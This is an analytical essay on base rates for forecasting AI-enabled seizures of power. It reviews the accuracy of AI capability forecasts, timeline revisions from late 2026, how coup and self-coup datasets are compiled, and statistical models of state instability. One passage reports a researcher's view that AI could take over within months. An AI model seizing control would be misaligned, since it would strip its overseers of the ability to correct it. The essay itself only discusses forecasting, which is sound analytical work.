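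Forecasters also underestimated results outside the benchmarks, so misjudged scores can't be the whole explanation. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

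Forecasters also underestimated AI's commercial success. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But the same respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%. Todd notes that most forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

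The evidence mostly suggests that forecasters erred by choosing the wrong reference class. People who extended AI's recent trend generally did better than those who relied on its long history of disappointments or on how difficult a test looked. A recent trend is also a kind of base rate, so these errors don't discredit the outside view. But forecasts that extend a trend will predict advances too late whenever progress speeds up.

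### Near-term accuracy and views on catastrophe

The people who forecast benchmarks best do not agree about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure gives no weight to a predictor that is uncorrelated with the outcome, and so far there is no sign that near-term accuracy shows whose long-term estimates are better.

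The 2025 survey had a similar result. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. This makes sense because people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects general AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away and doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards it well.

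Other measures of skill conflict on whether better forecasters give higher or lower estimates of risk. In the 2022 tournament, participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. A reader of the institute's announcement replied that some of the strongest forecasters elsewhere, including the team Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample and that they had noticed it partly because it fitted their own views.

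Forecasting records are therefore much more useful for estimating the chance of a jump in AI capability than the chance that someone would use the jump to seize power. Capability forecasts can be checked against new results every few months, but nobody has yet scored a forecast of such a seizure.

### The revisions of late 2026

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters brought their predicted dates for superhuman AI much closer. The most detailed revision came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. When that scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for general AI, but their median dates were later.

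The group's forecasts have since moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

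METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. It reached these forecasts by comparing several methods:

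| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's effect on research per point of Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

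The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods depend on METR's report or on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason. METR also said that it would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. When an uncertain measurement is far above what a model predicted, the true value is often between the two. Lifland and colleagues instead adjusted their model to fit the measurement, and could not work out why the model had been wrong.

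Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also lists many skeptics. Much of this movement was a response to METR's report, so a forecaster should not count each revision as separate evidence.

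### Forecasts that came true late or not at all

Many confident forecasts about AI have failed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) starts with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, who predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected humanlike computers by about 2010.

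Recent prominent forecasts have mostly failed too. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, of which only the Olympiad gold medal prediction succeeded. The failures include predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Neither the ledger nor the archive gives a base rate for AI forecasts in general, because the archive includes only failed or unsettled predictions and the ledger selects the most prominent ones, which may be more extreme than most.

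Some careful observers also expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) says he had seen good arguments that by August 2025 AI would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take people eight hours. The actual figure was a little over two hours. Company leaders were also mostly too optimistic, but Todd thinks people would have done well to assume that what those leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

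Scoring forecasts of when something will happen early on can reveal dates that were too late before it can reveal dates that were too early. Anyone who expected a gold medal in 2035 was proved wrong in 2025, but nobody can yet show that a forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027 is too early. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date, like most of those in the 2025 survey, avoid this problem because errors in either direction can be measured on that date.

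Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. Computers took almost four times as long to produce a chess champion as Simon and Newell expected, while AI appears to have solved a famous mathematical problem after less than a fifteenth of the time researchers predicted in 2024. A forecast that puts nearly all its probability on 2027 and 2028 leaves little room for errors this large.

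## How coups are counted

A base rate for AI-enabled coups has to come from older seizures of power. Political scientists' main lists of these range from 147 events to 1,161 because the compilers counted different things. A forecaster who doesn't know a list's rules can easily use the base rate of one kind of event to predict another.

### Deciding what counts

The political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, built one of the most widely used lists from 14 earlier datasets. The compilers of those datasets mostly agreed that a coup targets a country's leader. But some counted only soldiers as perpetrators, while others included civilian groups and even mercenaries. Powell and Thyne took a middle position and required only that the perpetrators belong to the state elite, whether as soldiers or civilians. This is one of their five rules:

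| Rule | Cases that show where the line falls |
|---|---|
| The target is the chief executive | Military pressure forced out Argentina's cabinet in 1959, but the president stayed, so this was not a coup. |
| The perpetrators come from within the state | Iranians overthrew their prime minister in 1953 with the CIA's help, which counts. The Tanzanian army drove out Uganda's Idi Amin in 1979, which does not. |
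| The act is illegal | A Thai general bluntly advised the prime minister to resign in 2008, which was legal pressure. |
| The attempt is overt | Haiti arrested eight police officers in 2000 over an alleged plot, but nobody had tried to take power. |
| A successful coup holds power for at least seven days | Soviet plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991, so their coup failed. |

Coup attempts by civilians count because civilians often start a coup and the army then decides whether it succeeds. Senegal's prime minister tried to take power in 1962 and failed because he could not win over enough of the military. A list of purely military coups would leave out such failures and make coups seem to succeed more often than they do. Plots and rumors do not count because the press often ignores them and governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for repression. There is no minimum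 number of deaths because most coups are bloodless.

Powell and Thyne admit that the seven-day test is somewhat arbitrary. An alternative is to ask whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, but that requires knowing what they wanted. The officers who seized power in Mauritania in 2005 held elections and barred members of the military from running. By the seven-day test their coup was a success, whatever their motives. Under this test, a new entry also stays provisional for a week. On the day of a coup attempt in Niger in August 2026, Powell and Thyne added it to their online list and left the outcome open.

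### From 2,141 candidates to 457 attempts

Powell and Thyne made their list in five steps:

1. They merged the 14 datasets, which gave 2,141 candidate events from 1950 to 2006.
2. Many entries had no day or month. They matched 882 of these to fuller entries in other datasets, which left 1,259.
3. For 377 of the 1,259, at least two datasets agreed on the exact date and outcome, so the events were easy to verify.
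4. They checked the other 882 against news archives and other historical accounts. They confirmed 73 and rejected 809.
5. They searched news reports up to 2010 for coups that the datasets had missed, and added seven.

The total is 377 + 73 + 7, or 457 coup attempts. Of these, 227 succeeded and 230 failed.

The 809 rejections show how much depends on the rules:

| Reason for rejection | Events |
|---|---|
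| No evidence that the event happened | 171 |
| No overt attempt to seize power (mostly plots and rumors) | 167 |
| Fighting by rebels or insurgents | 153 |
| Date too vague to tell which coup the source meant | 89 |
| Self-coup by the sitting leader | 52 |
| Challenge to someone other than the chief executive | 46 |
| Legal attempt to remove the leader | 45 |
| Popular protest | 43 |
| Assassination attempt with no wider plot to take power | 25 |
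| Action by foreign governments or mercenaries | 18 |

(The article's text puts the vaguely dated events at 139, but its table of percentages implies 89, and only 89 brings the total to 809.)

Powell and Thyne rejected 260 events because the information about them was poor. They could identify the other 549 but rejected them for not fitting their definition. They stress that most rejected events did fit the original compilers' definitions. With looser rules, the same sources could have produced a list of about 1,000 events, more than twice as long as theirs.

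Adding the 52 self-coups would increase the worldwide count by only 11%, but they matter most to anyone forecasting for a rich democracy. The 52 include only self-coups that other researchers had put on lists of coups, so 52 is not a good count of all self-coups.

The 457 attempts average about 7.5 a year worldwide, but few countries have had an average risk at any given time. Africa had 169 attempts and the Americas 145, while Europe had 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with 12 successful coups in 1963 and 12 in 1966, and have since become much less frequent. About half of all attempts succeeded, but the success rate was higher from 2003 to 2010, when 12 of 18 did.

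Powell and Thyne also found 38 events in a leading dataset of armed conflicts that they thought were really coups, so the same event can be counted in base rates for both coups and civil wars.

### Lists of other kinds of seizure

Other researchers have counted more kinds of event, or different ones:

| Dataset | What it counts | Period | Events | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | Attempts by state elites to unseat the chief executive | 1950–2010 | 457 | 7.5 |
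| Cline Center | Coups, failed attempts and foiled conspiracies, by insiders or outsiders | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 14 |
| Goldsmith | Rapid, illegal power grabs by sitting leaders | 1950–2022 | 147 | 2.0 |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Any expansion of power by a sitting leader that removes checks | 1918–2019 | 495 | 4.9 |

The largest list is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois. Its 1,161 events are 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that the authorities stopped before anyone acted. The perpetrators may or may not hold office, and the target can be a legislature or a court as well as the executive, so the list includes self-coups, which the center calls auto-coups.

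A second list, Colpus, records who carried out each coup, what they wanted and how they were connected to the ruling regime. Chin, Carter and Wright built it because no global dataset covered all of this (*The Varieties of Coups D'état*, 2021). These details help when a forecast concerns one type of coup. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre sorted 474 coups by leader (*Coup leaders*, 2023) and found that civilians led only a few, so a base rate for all coups mostly reflects coups by soldiers.

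Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, compiled a list of 147 self-coups from eight datasets and his own research, and found that the datasets were often inconsistent with one another. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, drew on 11 datasets and covered both democracies and autocracies, with Viktor Orbán's growing power in Hungary and Xi Jinping's in China as examples. They counted 495 takeovers by only 279 leaders, or nearly two each. A leader who has removed one check seems quite likely to remove another, so these events are far from independent, and a rate per leader may be more useful than a rate per country-year.

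These lists count different kinds of events, so 147 self-coups and 457 coup attempts can both be correct. By definition, no event should appear on both Powell and Thyne's list and Goldsmith's, so a forecaster interested in any sudden, illegal seizure by insiders can add their yearly rates. Adding Baturo and Tolstrup's rate as well would count many self-coups twice, because they are also incumbent takeovers. The Cline Center's list already includes both coups and self-coups, so the forecaster can use it alone after removing the conspiracies. If the forecast is about a leader who might use AI to escape the courts, the lists of self-coups and incumbent takeovers are a closer match than a list of coups.

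Whether an event counts as a self-coup or a slower takeover can depend on a court ruling. In 2017 Bolivia's courts allowed the president, Evo Morales, to avoid his term limit. Chin and Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, did not count this as a self-coup because the procedure was constitutional, although they agreed it might have damaged democracy. Baturo and Tolstrup treat avoiding term limits as a typical form of takeover. A list of self-coups can therefore miss the most successful cases if the leader controls the courts.

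Chin and Wright counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the previous ten years. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. One reason for the difference is that a leader already commands the army and the police. Another may be that failed self-coups are harder to see. If a president asks the generals for support, is refused and drops the idea, there may be no overt act to record. Missing such failures would make the true success rate lower than the recorded rate, by an unknown amount.

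Counts also change when researchers revise their lists of past events. The Cline Center had 975 events in December 2022 and 1,161 by February 2026, an increase of 19%. According to its record of changes, 113 of the 186 additions came from checking older lists, including 66 from events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Half of the net increase was in conspiracies. The center also recoded an attempted coup in Brazil in December 2022 as a conspiracy. Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that they would substantially revise their data. Anyone who publishes a base rate from these sources should therefore give the dataset's version as well as its name.

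### Coups that the lists miss

Compilers can only apply a rule to events they know about. Powell and Thyne cited the *New York Times* for 77% of the events on their original list, and they checked whether this had biased the results. They reasoned that if Western papers had ignored some regions, alleged coups from those regions would more often be impossible to verify. They found no significant difference between regions or periods.

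Powell later co-wrote a criticism of that test. If the earlier datasets relied on the same newspapers, coups that those newspapers did not report would never have become candidates, so nobody would have tried to verify them. In *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) therefore compiled a new list for Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia from 1949 to 1968. They used Arabic and English newspapers, specialist histories, memoirs, and declassified British and American documents, and looked at existing lists only after they had made their own.

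They found 62 events. All 12 of Syria's successful coups were already in at least one dataset, and so were all but one of its failed coups. But the three countries had 40 plots and rumors between them, and the Cline Center's data contained only six. Saudi Arabia had nine, none of which were in the center's data. For example, the main Western sources never mentioned a 1955 plot by Egyptian-trained officers to abolish the monarchy and kill several members of the royal family, though the authorities uncovered it and executed the plotters.

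This makes a large difference to any estimate of how often plotters go ahead. About three-quarters of the known schemes in the Cline Center's data for the three countries led to an attempt, compared with about a third in the fuller record. Even a third is probably too high, since some plots leave no trace in any archive, though the government or its rivals may have invented some of the 40.

Ben Hammou and colleagues concluded that existing data on successful and failed coups are largely adequate, but datasets can still give different counts. For Syria in the same twenty years, Powell and Thyne list six successful coups and Colpus lists 12. The compilers knew of nearly the same events but interpreted them differently. Counts of failed coups can also depend on which sources the compilers found. Powell and Thyne counted a failed Syrian coup in August 1968, but Colpus excludes it because its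 compilers had found only late reports from one Lebanese newspaper whose ideology differed from the Syrian government's. Ben Hammou and colleagues found reports in several regional newspapers, some from within days of the event.

The study covers only three countries, all undemocratic. Western governments and newspapers followed the Middle East closely at the time, so coverage of plots may be even worse elsewhere. Base rates are most reliable for successful coups and least reliable for anything that begins with a plot.

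### The US Capitol and South Korea

The datasets differ on two recent events in established democracies. On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. The Cline Center took almost two years to settle on its current classification of the attack.

The center's five criteria are that someone initiates the event, the target has real control over national policy, the threat to the target's power is credible, the means are illegal or irregular, and the effort is organized. Two days after the attack, the center's researchers could not tell whether anyone had organized it, or whether the attackers wanted to change who controlled the government or only to disrupt its work. By January 27 they had enough evidence on both points, and the Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Coup* (2021) classified the attack as an attempted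 dissident coup. A dissident coup is one by a small group of discontented people, who can be civilians.

In December 2022, after witnesses had testified to a US House committee, the center added a second label, "auto-coup", to the attack. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) cites credible evidence that Trump was actively involved in trying to displace the authority of Congress. The attack is still one event in the dataset, but it appears in a search for either type, so adding the totals for dissident coups and auto-coups would count it twice. A release that month dropped the "dissident" label by mistake, and a Cline Center (2022) correction restored it a week later.

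Chin and Wright also list a self-coup attempt by Trump, but they cite different acts, namely his pressure on local officials and on Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the result, which did not require a riot. Powell and Thyne's rules exclude the event whether one sees it as an attack by a crowd or as a power grab by the president. The crowd was not part of the state elite and targeted Congress, and a president who tries to stay in power is not unseating the chief executive. Whether the event fits Goldsmith's definition depends on which of those two views one takes. Baturo and Tolstrup's data end in 2019, before the event.

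There is less doubt about who was responsible in South Korea's case. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, and GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that elite military units mobilized to occupy key institutions. According to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, the National Assembly voted just after 1 a.m. to demand an end to martial law, and Yoon gave way at about 4:30. All 190 members present voted for the demand, including 18 from his own party.

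A president of South Korea can lawfully declare martial law, so Yoon's declaration alone did not make this a self-coup. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* explains that the constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so a president can't use martial law to stop the Assembly. GIGA's researchers and Chin and Wright all call the event a self-coup, and it fits the Cline Center's definition of an attempted auto-coup. It does not fit Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, because Yoon was the chief executive. It happened too late to be included in Goldsmith's list or Baturo and Tolstrup's.

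In OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), the political scientist Aurel Croissant identifies the same essential feature in both cases, an attempt to stop another branch of government from doing its constitutional duties. On that view, the target makes the event a self-coup, even if a leader's supporters carry it out. The datasets disagree mainly on this point. Researchers who want to explain why governments fall have good reason to leave both events out, while those who want to know how often someone tries to escape the checks on power need to include them.

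Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reference class contains 25 established democracies, each observed for 80 years, and these two events are the only candidates. Under Powell and Thyne's rules, there are no events in 2,000 country-years. Counting the Capitol alone gives a rate of 0.05% a year. Counting both gives 0.1% a year, or about a 5% chance for one country over fifty years. South Korea has been a democracy only since 1987, so a forecaster could also exclude it as too young, but should decide that before looking at what happened there.

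A very broad definition can also produce a misleading rate. In early 2021, as KTVZ reported, the Cline Center's data contained only two other American events: a 1948 conspiracy by members of the Communist Party, and the 1996 murder of an Arkansas family by white supremacists who hoped to found their own nation. Three events in about 76 years is a rate of 4% a year, but very few people who ask about the risk of a coup in the United States have events like the Arkansas murders in mind.

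### From a count to a forecast

Even a good list of coups can lead to a bad forecast if the arithmetic or the definitions don't match the question. In August 2024 a public forecasting site opened the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2024). Each forecast covered the six months from the day it was made. One participant posted on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) site that Powell and Thyne's data for 1960 to 2023 gave an average of 1.65 successful African coups a year.

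If coups arrive independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − *e*^(−1.65), or 81%. The participant halved this to get 40% for six months. But it is the rate that should be halved, not the probability:

1 − *e*^(−1.65 × 0.5) = 1 − *e*^(−0.825) = 56%

Halving the 81% annual chance of at least one coup gives about 40% for six months, which is too low. If each half of the year had a 40% chance, the chance of a year without a coup would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the chance of at least one would be 64% instead of 81%. A 56% chance for each half gives the correct 81%. Halving works well only for rare events. At 2% a year, it gives 1% for six months, which is almost exactly right.

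The definitions did not match either. The site quoted Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup but replaced their seven-day rule with its own test of success. The perpetrators had to remove the leadership, establish control over the government and military, and keep it "without immediate and significant resistance". Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, but the site counted them, including a government's refusal to leave office after losing a fair election. A base rate from Powell and Thyne's data was therefore probably a little too low for this question, and a careful forecaster would have added a rate for successful African self-coups.

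The choice of period mattered more than either definition. Another participant in the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) discussion guessed from a chart of the same record that 30% to 35% of six-month periods since 2000 had contained a successful coup. The site's introduction listed nine African coups from 2020 to 2023. That is about 1.9 a year up to the day the question opened, which implies a 62% chance of at least one coup in six months. Each period is defensible. The longest has the most data but includes the Cold War, when coups were more common. The shortest is the most recent, but it drew attention because it had so many coups.

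The combined forecast of all participants was 53% in the first month. No successful coup followed for more than a year, and by the last scoring period the forecast had dropped to 28%. Then, in October 2025, an elite army unit seized power in Madagascar. At 1.65 coups a year, the chance of a gap that long was about 16%, so the gap was only weak evidence that coups had become rarer. One more year without a coup would have lowered the average since 1960 from 1.65 to about 1.62, and the six-month forecast by less than a percentage point. A larger drop makes sense only if the forecaster thinks the coup rate changes quickly.

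Coups may cluster in time. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and a foiled one in Benin, all within eight weeks. Clusters like this don't fit a constant rate, which also assigns the same risk to a long-stable country as to one that had a coup last year. Political scientists therefore build statistical models to estimate each country's risk.

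## Statistical models of political instability and state collapse

A statistical model can give each country its own starting probability by comparing it with past country-years that had a similar government, level of development and neighborhood. The best-known models come from a US project that began in 1994. They have ranked countries by risk fairly well, but people have often assumed that a high rank means a far higher probability than it does, and the most famous model became less accurate after 2004.

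### The State Failure Task Force

The State Failure Task Force, a group of academics consulting for the CIA, set out to predict state failure at Vice President Al Gore's request. Strictly speaking, a state fails when its central authority collapses, as Somalia's did in the early 1990s. That has happened too rarely for statistical analysis, so the task force widened the outcome to the onset of instability in general, which also covers civil wars, adverse regime changes and mass killings by governments. It later took the more accurate name Political Instability Task Force.

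Widening the outcome from state collapse to political instability gave the researchers enough cases, but it also changed what they were forecasting. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) lists 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. It counts civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. It also counts adverse regime changes, which usually means a fall of six or more points within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. Events that overlapped or followed each other within five years count as one episode, and about half of the episodes combine several types of event. The list includes France's change of regime in 1958 and the conflict in Northern Ireland, recorded as an ethnic war in the United Kingdom from 1971 to 1982, although neither state collapsed as Somalia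 did.

The 141 onsets occurred over about 7,500 country-years, a base rate of 1.9% a year. The rate of outright collapse is at most that high and probably much lower.

According to a critical essay from the Cato Institute, analysts invented the category of "failed state" first and then built datasets around it, with no agreed definition. The category may group events with different causes, such as civil wars and bloodless coups. Goldstone and colleagues expected to need a separate model for each kind of instability, but found that one short list of predictors worked for both civil wars and regime changes. This is a fair reason to use the category for forecasting, but weaker evidence that the events are alike, since some of the predictors mattered much more for one kind than for the other.

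### Why the first forecasts were too high

The task force saved work by using a *case-control* design, which medical researchers use to study rare diseases. It collected data on every failure but only on a random sample of the country-years without one. Failures are therefore much more common in the sample than in the world.

Suppose a researcher compares all 100 failures from 6,000 country-years with a sample of 300 stable country-years (these numbers are invented). A combination of traits appears in 60 of the failures and 20 of the stable cases, so 75% of the sampled country-years with those traits ended in failure. But the 300 stable cases were sampled from 5,900. If 20 in 300 have the traits, so do about 393 of the 5,900, and the actual chance of failure for a country-year with those traits is 60 / (60 + 393), or about 13%.

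King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, found that the task force had left out this correction. It is easiest to make with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

real odds = sample odds × [*r* / (1 − *r*)] / [*s* / (1 − *s*)]

Here *r* is the share of the world's country-years that end in failure, and *s* is the share in the sample. For the task force's model, the correction divides the odds by about 21. The political scientist Gary King gave two examples in a blog post, *State Failure* (2005). The task force had put Brazil's probability of failure at 72%, or odds of 2.57. Dividing by 21 gives odds of 0.12, or a probability of 11%. Somalia's forecast falls from 45% to 4%.

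The correction lowers every probability but leaves the order of the countries unchanged. A reader could still use the original list to decide which countries to watch, but planning a budget around a 72% chance of collapse in Brazil would have been a serious mistake.

The error also affected when the task force raised an alarm. The task force predicted failure wherever the model gave a probability of at least 26%, which falls to 1.6% after correction. An alarm at that level makes sense if missing a failure is about 60 times as bad as a false alarm, because (1 − 0.0163) / 0.0163 is 60. King and Zeng thought the task force might have meant to use a ratio of three. They did not say that 60 was too high, since people in a country at risk might want an even higher ratio, and they proposed asking policymakers what ratio they would choose.

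King and Zeng praised the task force's data as the best available and used them to build a more accurate model. The correction improved the model most, followed by the use of neural networks, which can detect complicated combinations of causes, and the averaging of forecasts from several networks. Extra predictors and better treatment of missing data helped less.

The task force left the United States out of every analysis because the government required it to. King raised the omission after Hurricane Katrina in September 2005, when a third of the New Orleans police did not report for work and most of the others had barricaded themselves in. He thought the city fitted the task force's definition of a partial collapse of authority, and doubted that either model could have predicted it. Both models give each country one score a year, so they can't forecast the collapse of a single city's institutions.

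### Four predictors

The task force's main answer to these problems was a model by Goldstone and colleagues. They left out episodes in countries too new to have data from two years earlier, and a few that began too early, which reduced the 141 onsets to 117. They then matched each onset with three stable country-years from the same region and year as controls, for a total of 351. For an African country that became unstable in 1969, for example, they chose three African countries that were stable from 1965 to 1971 and compared all four using data from 1967. Matching ensures that the model's accuracy doesn't come merely from Africa having had more onsets than Europe. They drew three separate sets of controls to check that the results did not depend on which ones were chosen.

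The model uses four of the many variables tested. The most powerful is the type of government, divided into five categories according to how a country chooses its leader and how freely people can take part in politics. *Factionalism* is Polity's term for sharply polarized politics between uncompromising blocs.

| Condition two years earlier | Odds of an onset | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 37 times as high | full autocracy |
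| Partial autocracy | 6.4 times | full autocracy |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 times | full autocracy |
| Full democracy | 2.7 times (not statistically significant) | full autocracy |
| Armed conflict in at least four neighboring states | 22 times | fewer or none |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | 6.6 times | low (25th percentile) |
| State discrimination against a minority | 1.9 times | no such discrimination |

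The figure of 37 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.5 to 101. Infant mortality is a rough indicator of poverty and of how well a government functions. King and Zeng also used it. They gave the example of Cuba, where the health minister held a meeting to investigate every infant death and the rate was lower than in the United States. They listed exceptions, such as natural disasters that overwhelm even a conscientious government, and World Health Organization programs that save infants with less help from the state.

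The model correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the controls. Goldstone and colleagues compared it with a model using variables from a well-known study of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin, including income, population, mountainous terrain and oil exports. That model classified about 71% of the same cases correctly. Neural networks did not do substantially better than the simple model. The simple model was slightly more accurate within sub-Saharan Africa alone, and about 75% accurate four years ahead.

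The political scientist James Vreeland objected to the factionalism measure. Polity's coders base it partly on low-level violence, such as attacks on voters during elections, so a model that uses it to predict civil war may be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to the model. If factionalism were only a stand-in for unrest, its effect should have shrunk. It hardly changed, and the added measures didn't make the model more accurate.

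The test answers much of Vreeland's objection, but only as far as the added measures capture the unrest that the coders saw. It can't rule out hindsight, because a coder who labels a country's politics after a war has begun may find factionalism more easily than one who decides beforehand, and adding a measure of protest would not reveal the difference. Someone who only wants a forecast can accept a measure that includes early violence, as long as the coders record it before the war.

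### From 80% accuracy to a 7% chance

To see how useful the model would have been in practice, Goldstone and colleagues imagined an analyst who had it in 1994. The analyst ranked every eligible country for each year from 1995 to 2004, using conditions from two years before and estimating the weights only from earlier years. Countries with ongoing conflicts or fewer than two years of independence were not eligible. This time the researchers corrected for the sampling, following King and Zeng's method. The result was:

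| Model's ranking | Country-years with an onset | Stable country-years | Chance of an onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
| Other four-fifths | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |
| All | 21 | 1,225 | 1.7% |

The top fifth of country-years contained 18 of the 21 onsets (86%), but also 233 country-years without one, or about 13 for every onset. A country in the top fifth had a little over four times the base rate chance of an onset, but still a 93% chance of staying stable that year. Among the rest, the chance of an onset was about one in 330.

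Accuracy is a poor summary of such a record. The model classified 81% of the 1,246 country-years correctly. Always predicting stability would have been right 98% of the time but would have missed every onset.

In Goldstone and colleagues' matched sample, 87% of the country-years in the top tenth had an onset two years later. In their worldwide test, the top tenth contained 14 onsets among about 125 country-years, a rate of 11%. The rates differ because onsets made up a quarter of the matched sample by design, but less than 2% of the worldwide data.

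The two top tenths also contain different kinds of country. A tenth of the matched sample is about 47 country-years, so 87% means roughly 41 onsets and six controls, or 1.7% of the 351 controls. If the controls were typical of all stable country-years, a worldwide group with such high scores would include only the riskiest 2% or 3% of country-years, and about 28% of those would have an onset. This estimate is rough because the controls came disproportionately from unstable regions, but even for the most extreme cases the chance of an onset is far below 87%.

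The study's yearly rate of 11% implies that a country that stayed in the top tenth would have a 45% chance of an onset over five years and a 70% chance over ten. This agrees with Goldstone and colleagues' estimate that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth would have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. A forecaster can therefore describe the same country as 89% likely to remain stable next year or 70% likely to become unstable within a decade.

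The test was not fully independent. The imaginary analyst estimated the weights from earlier years, but the researchers had already used data up to 2003 to choose the four predictors and the five types of government. Those data included 17 of the 21 onsets. The other four came from a later update, and the model placed three of them in its top fifth. This result is encouraging, but four cases are too few to provide strong evidence.

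### The loss of accuracy after 2004

A better test became possible once more years had passed. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) reassessed the model and found that it performed relatively poorly in the more recent period. Such a decline can make a warning much less informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that the fifth of country-years with the highest predicted risk included only 40% of onsets instead of 86%. A random fifth would include about 20%, so a flagged country would have twice the average risk instead of more than four times. At a base rate of 1.7%, its chance of an onset would be 3.4%.

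Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 did not fully explain the decline. The uprisings were a plausible cause because they took place in autocracies, and the model treats full autocracy as the safest kind of government. Bowlsby and colleagues also found that the model's accuracy had varied a great deal over time and peaked in 1995 to 2004, the same years that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test.

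Chance could explain part of the fall, because with only about twenty onsets in a decade, the share that a model predicts could easily change by 15 percentage points. The researchers' choice of predictors could also explain some of it. They tried many variables and kept those that best fitted data up to 2003, which would make the model look better in 1995 to 2004 than in the decade after. But this can't explain why the model was also less accurate before 1995, because those years were part of the same data.

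Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. They found similar problems with a model that Erica Chenoweth (one of Bowlsby's co-authors) and Jay Ulfelder had built for nonviolent uprisings, and with one that Håvard Hegre and colleagues had built for the start and continuation of armed conflicts. The task force's way of classifying governments is therefore unlikely to be the only source of the problems.

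If the causes of political instability change every decade or two, an old base rate is less certain than its sample size suggests. Fifty years of data provide thousands of country-years, but only a few periods from which to learn how much a new period can differ. A forecaster can allow for this by testing a model on several separate decades and using the worst result as well as the average.

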